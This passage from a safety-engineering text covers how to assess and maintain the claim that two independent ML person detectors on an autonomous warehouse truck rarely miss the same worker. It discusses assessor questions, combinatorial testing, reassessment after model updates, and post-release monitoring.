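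Kurzidem and colleagues recognise that most public datasets show people walking or standing upright, and that detectors trained on them may miss someone who is crouching. They recommend combining several models but do not discuss whether models trained on such datasets would miss the same people. For unusual postures, they propose conventional motion detection, which shares no training data with the detector. This suits their fixed ceiling cameras but would work less well on the truck, where the whole image moves as the truck drives. It could also miss a worker who kneels without moving.

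### The assessor's questions

An assessor can test the truck's claim with the following questions.

1. **What rate, place and software versions does the claim cover?** A claim that the detectors are "diverse" or "independent" gives the assessor nothing to measure.
2. **What evidence is there apart from the suppliers' names?** Engineers often offer different vendors as proof, but the truck's original detectors came from different vendors and still jointly missed 40 people.
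3. **Which images and filters shaped each backbone?** If a supplier does not know or will not disclose its pretraining data, the engineer should treat the data as possibly shared. A good joint test can still support the claim, but the engineer has less basis for choosing which rare conditions to include.
4. **How many joint misses occurred in each condition?** A total can hide a test that consisted almost entirely of easy cases.
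5. **Who had access to the test images, and who labelled them?** The results are too favourable if a supplier tuned its detector on the images, or if annotators checked only the cases on which the detectors disagreed.
6. **Does the truck run exactly what the engineer tested?** An old certificate often remains in the file after a supplier has updated a backbone.

Testing only in easy conditions would make the original pair appear to meet the allowance. The detectors jointly missed 2 of the 97,000 people who were upright, visible and well lit, which gives a ρ of about 0.05 and an upper bound of 6.5 in 100,000. With all 100,000 people in the test, the upper bound is 52 in 100,000.

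Testing each difficult condition separately may not be enough either. In an example from Werling and colleagues, a team studies four influences on the distance at which a sensor detects an obstacle. When the team changes one influence at a time over 100 trials, it finds two that matter. When it tests all 16 combinations in only 96 trials, it also finds a third, whose effect depends on the vehicle's speed. The truck's engineer could combine kneeling, dim light, a hooded coat and partial cover in the same way. A detector might recognize a kneeling worker in good light and a standing worker in the dark, but miss a worker kneeling in the dark.

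### Reassessment after a model change

A joint test result applies only to the pair of detectors tested, so either supplier can invalidate it by changing its detector. Suppose the monitor's supplier adopts a newer public backbone, and the monitor's own misses fall from 120 to 90 in 100,000. If the new backbone is more similar to the primary model's, joint misses could still rise from 12 to 35. The truck would then be less safe, even though the supplier would be reporting an improvement in good faith.

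The contracts should therefore require both suppliers to announce any change to weights, training data, thresholds or image processing before they install it. The engineer then updates the affected rows of the dependent failure table and repeats the joint test. New cameras or camera positions also require new recordings.

Compressing a model also counts as a change. Paterson and colleagues apply AMLAS's deployment stage to every update as well as to the first installation. In their example, developers store the weights at lower precision to suit the vehicle's computer, then rerun the verification tests on that hardware. Lower precision might change only a few borderline scores, but some of those could be for people the other detector misses.

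As long as the cameras stay the same, the truck's engineer can repeat the test on recordings instead of staging 100,000 encounters again. Werling and colleagues do this in BMW's trials. They record all the sensor data, along with the information they need to judge the results, and run each new software version on the recordings. The engineer should keep the recordings secret from the suppliers and include some new ones each time, because repeated pass or fail results gradually reveal what the test contains.

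Betschinske and colleagues report that ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to monitor vehicles after release, partly to check whether their estimate of the remaining risk was accurate. Joint misses are hard to monitor because neither detector raises an alarm. A fleet of 100 trucks that each run 5,000 hours a year would meet about 5,000 people a year. At the maximum allowed rate, both detectors would miss someone about once every two years, so the manufacturer could not use accidents to confirm within a reasonable time that the system stays within that rate.

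The laser scanner provides earlier warning. Whenever it stops the truck and neither detector has reported a person, the truck can save the images for review. Most will show pallets or dropped cardboard, but any that show a worker are joint misses in which nobody was hurt.

Changes in the warehouse can invalidate the claim even if the software stays the same. Paterson and colleagues describe a system for diagnosing prostate cancer. Its use in clinics revealed hazards that its designers had not identified, which led to a review of the original hazard analysis. The truck's engineer should likewise review the truck's hazard analysis if the warehouse introduces new protective clothing, changes its lighting or starts storing goods that people must kneel to reach.
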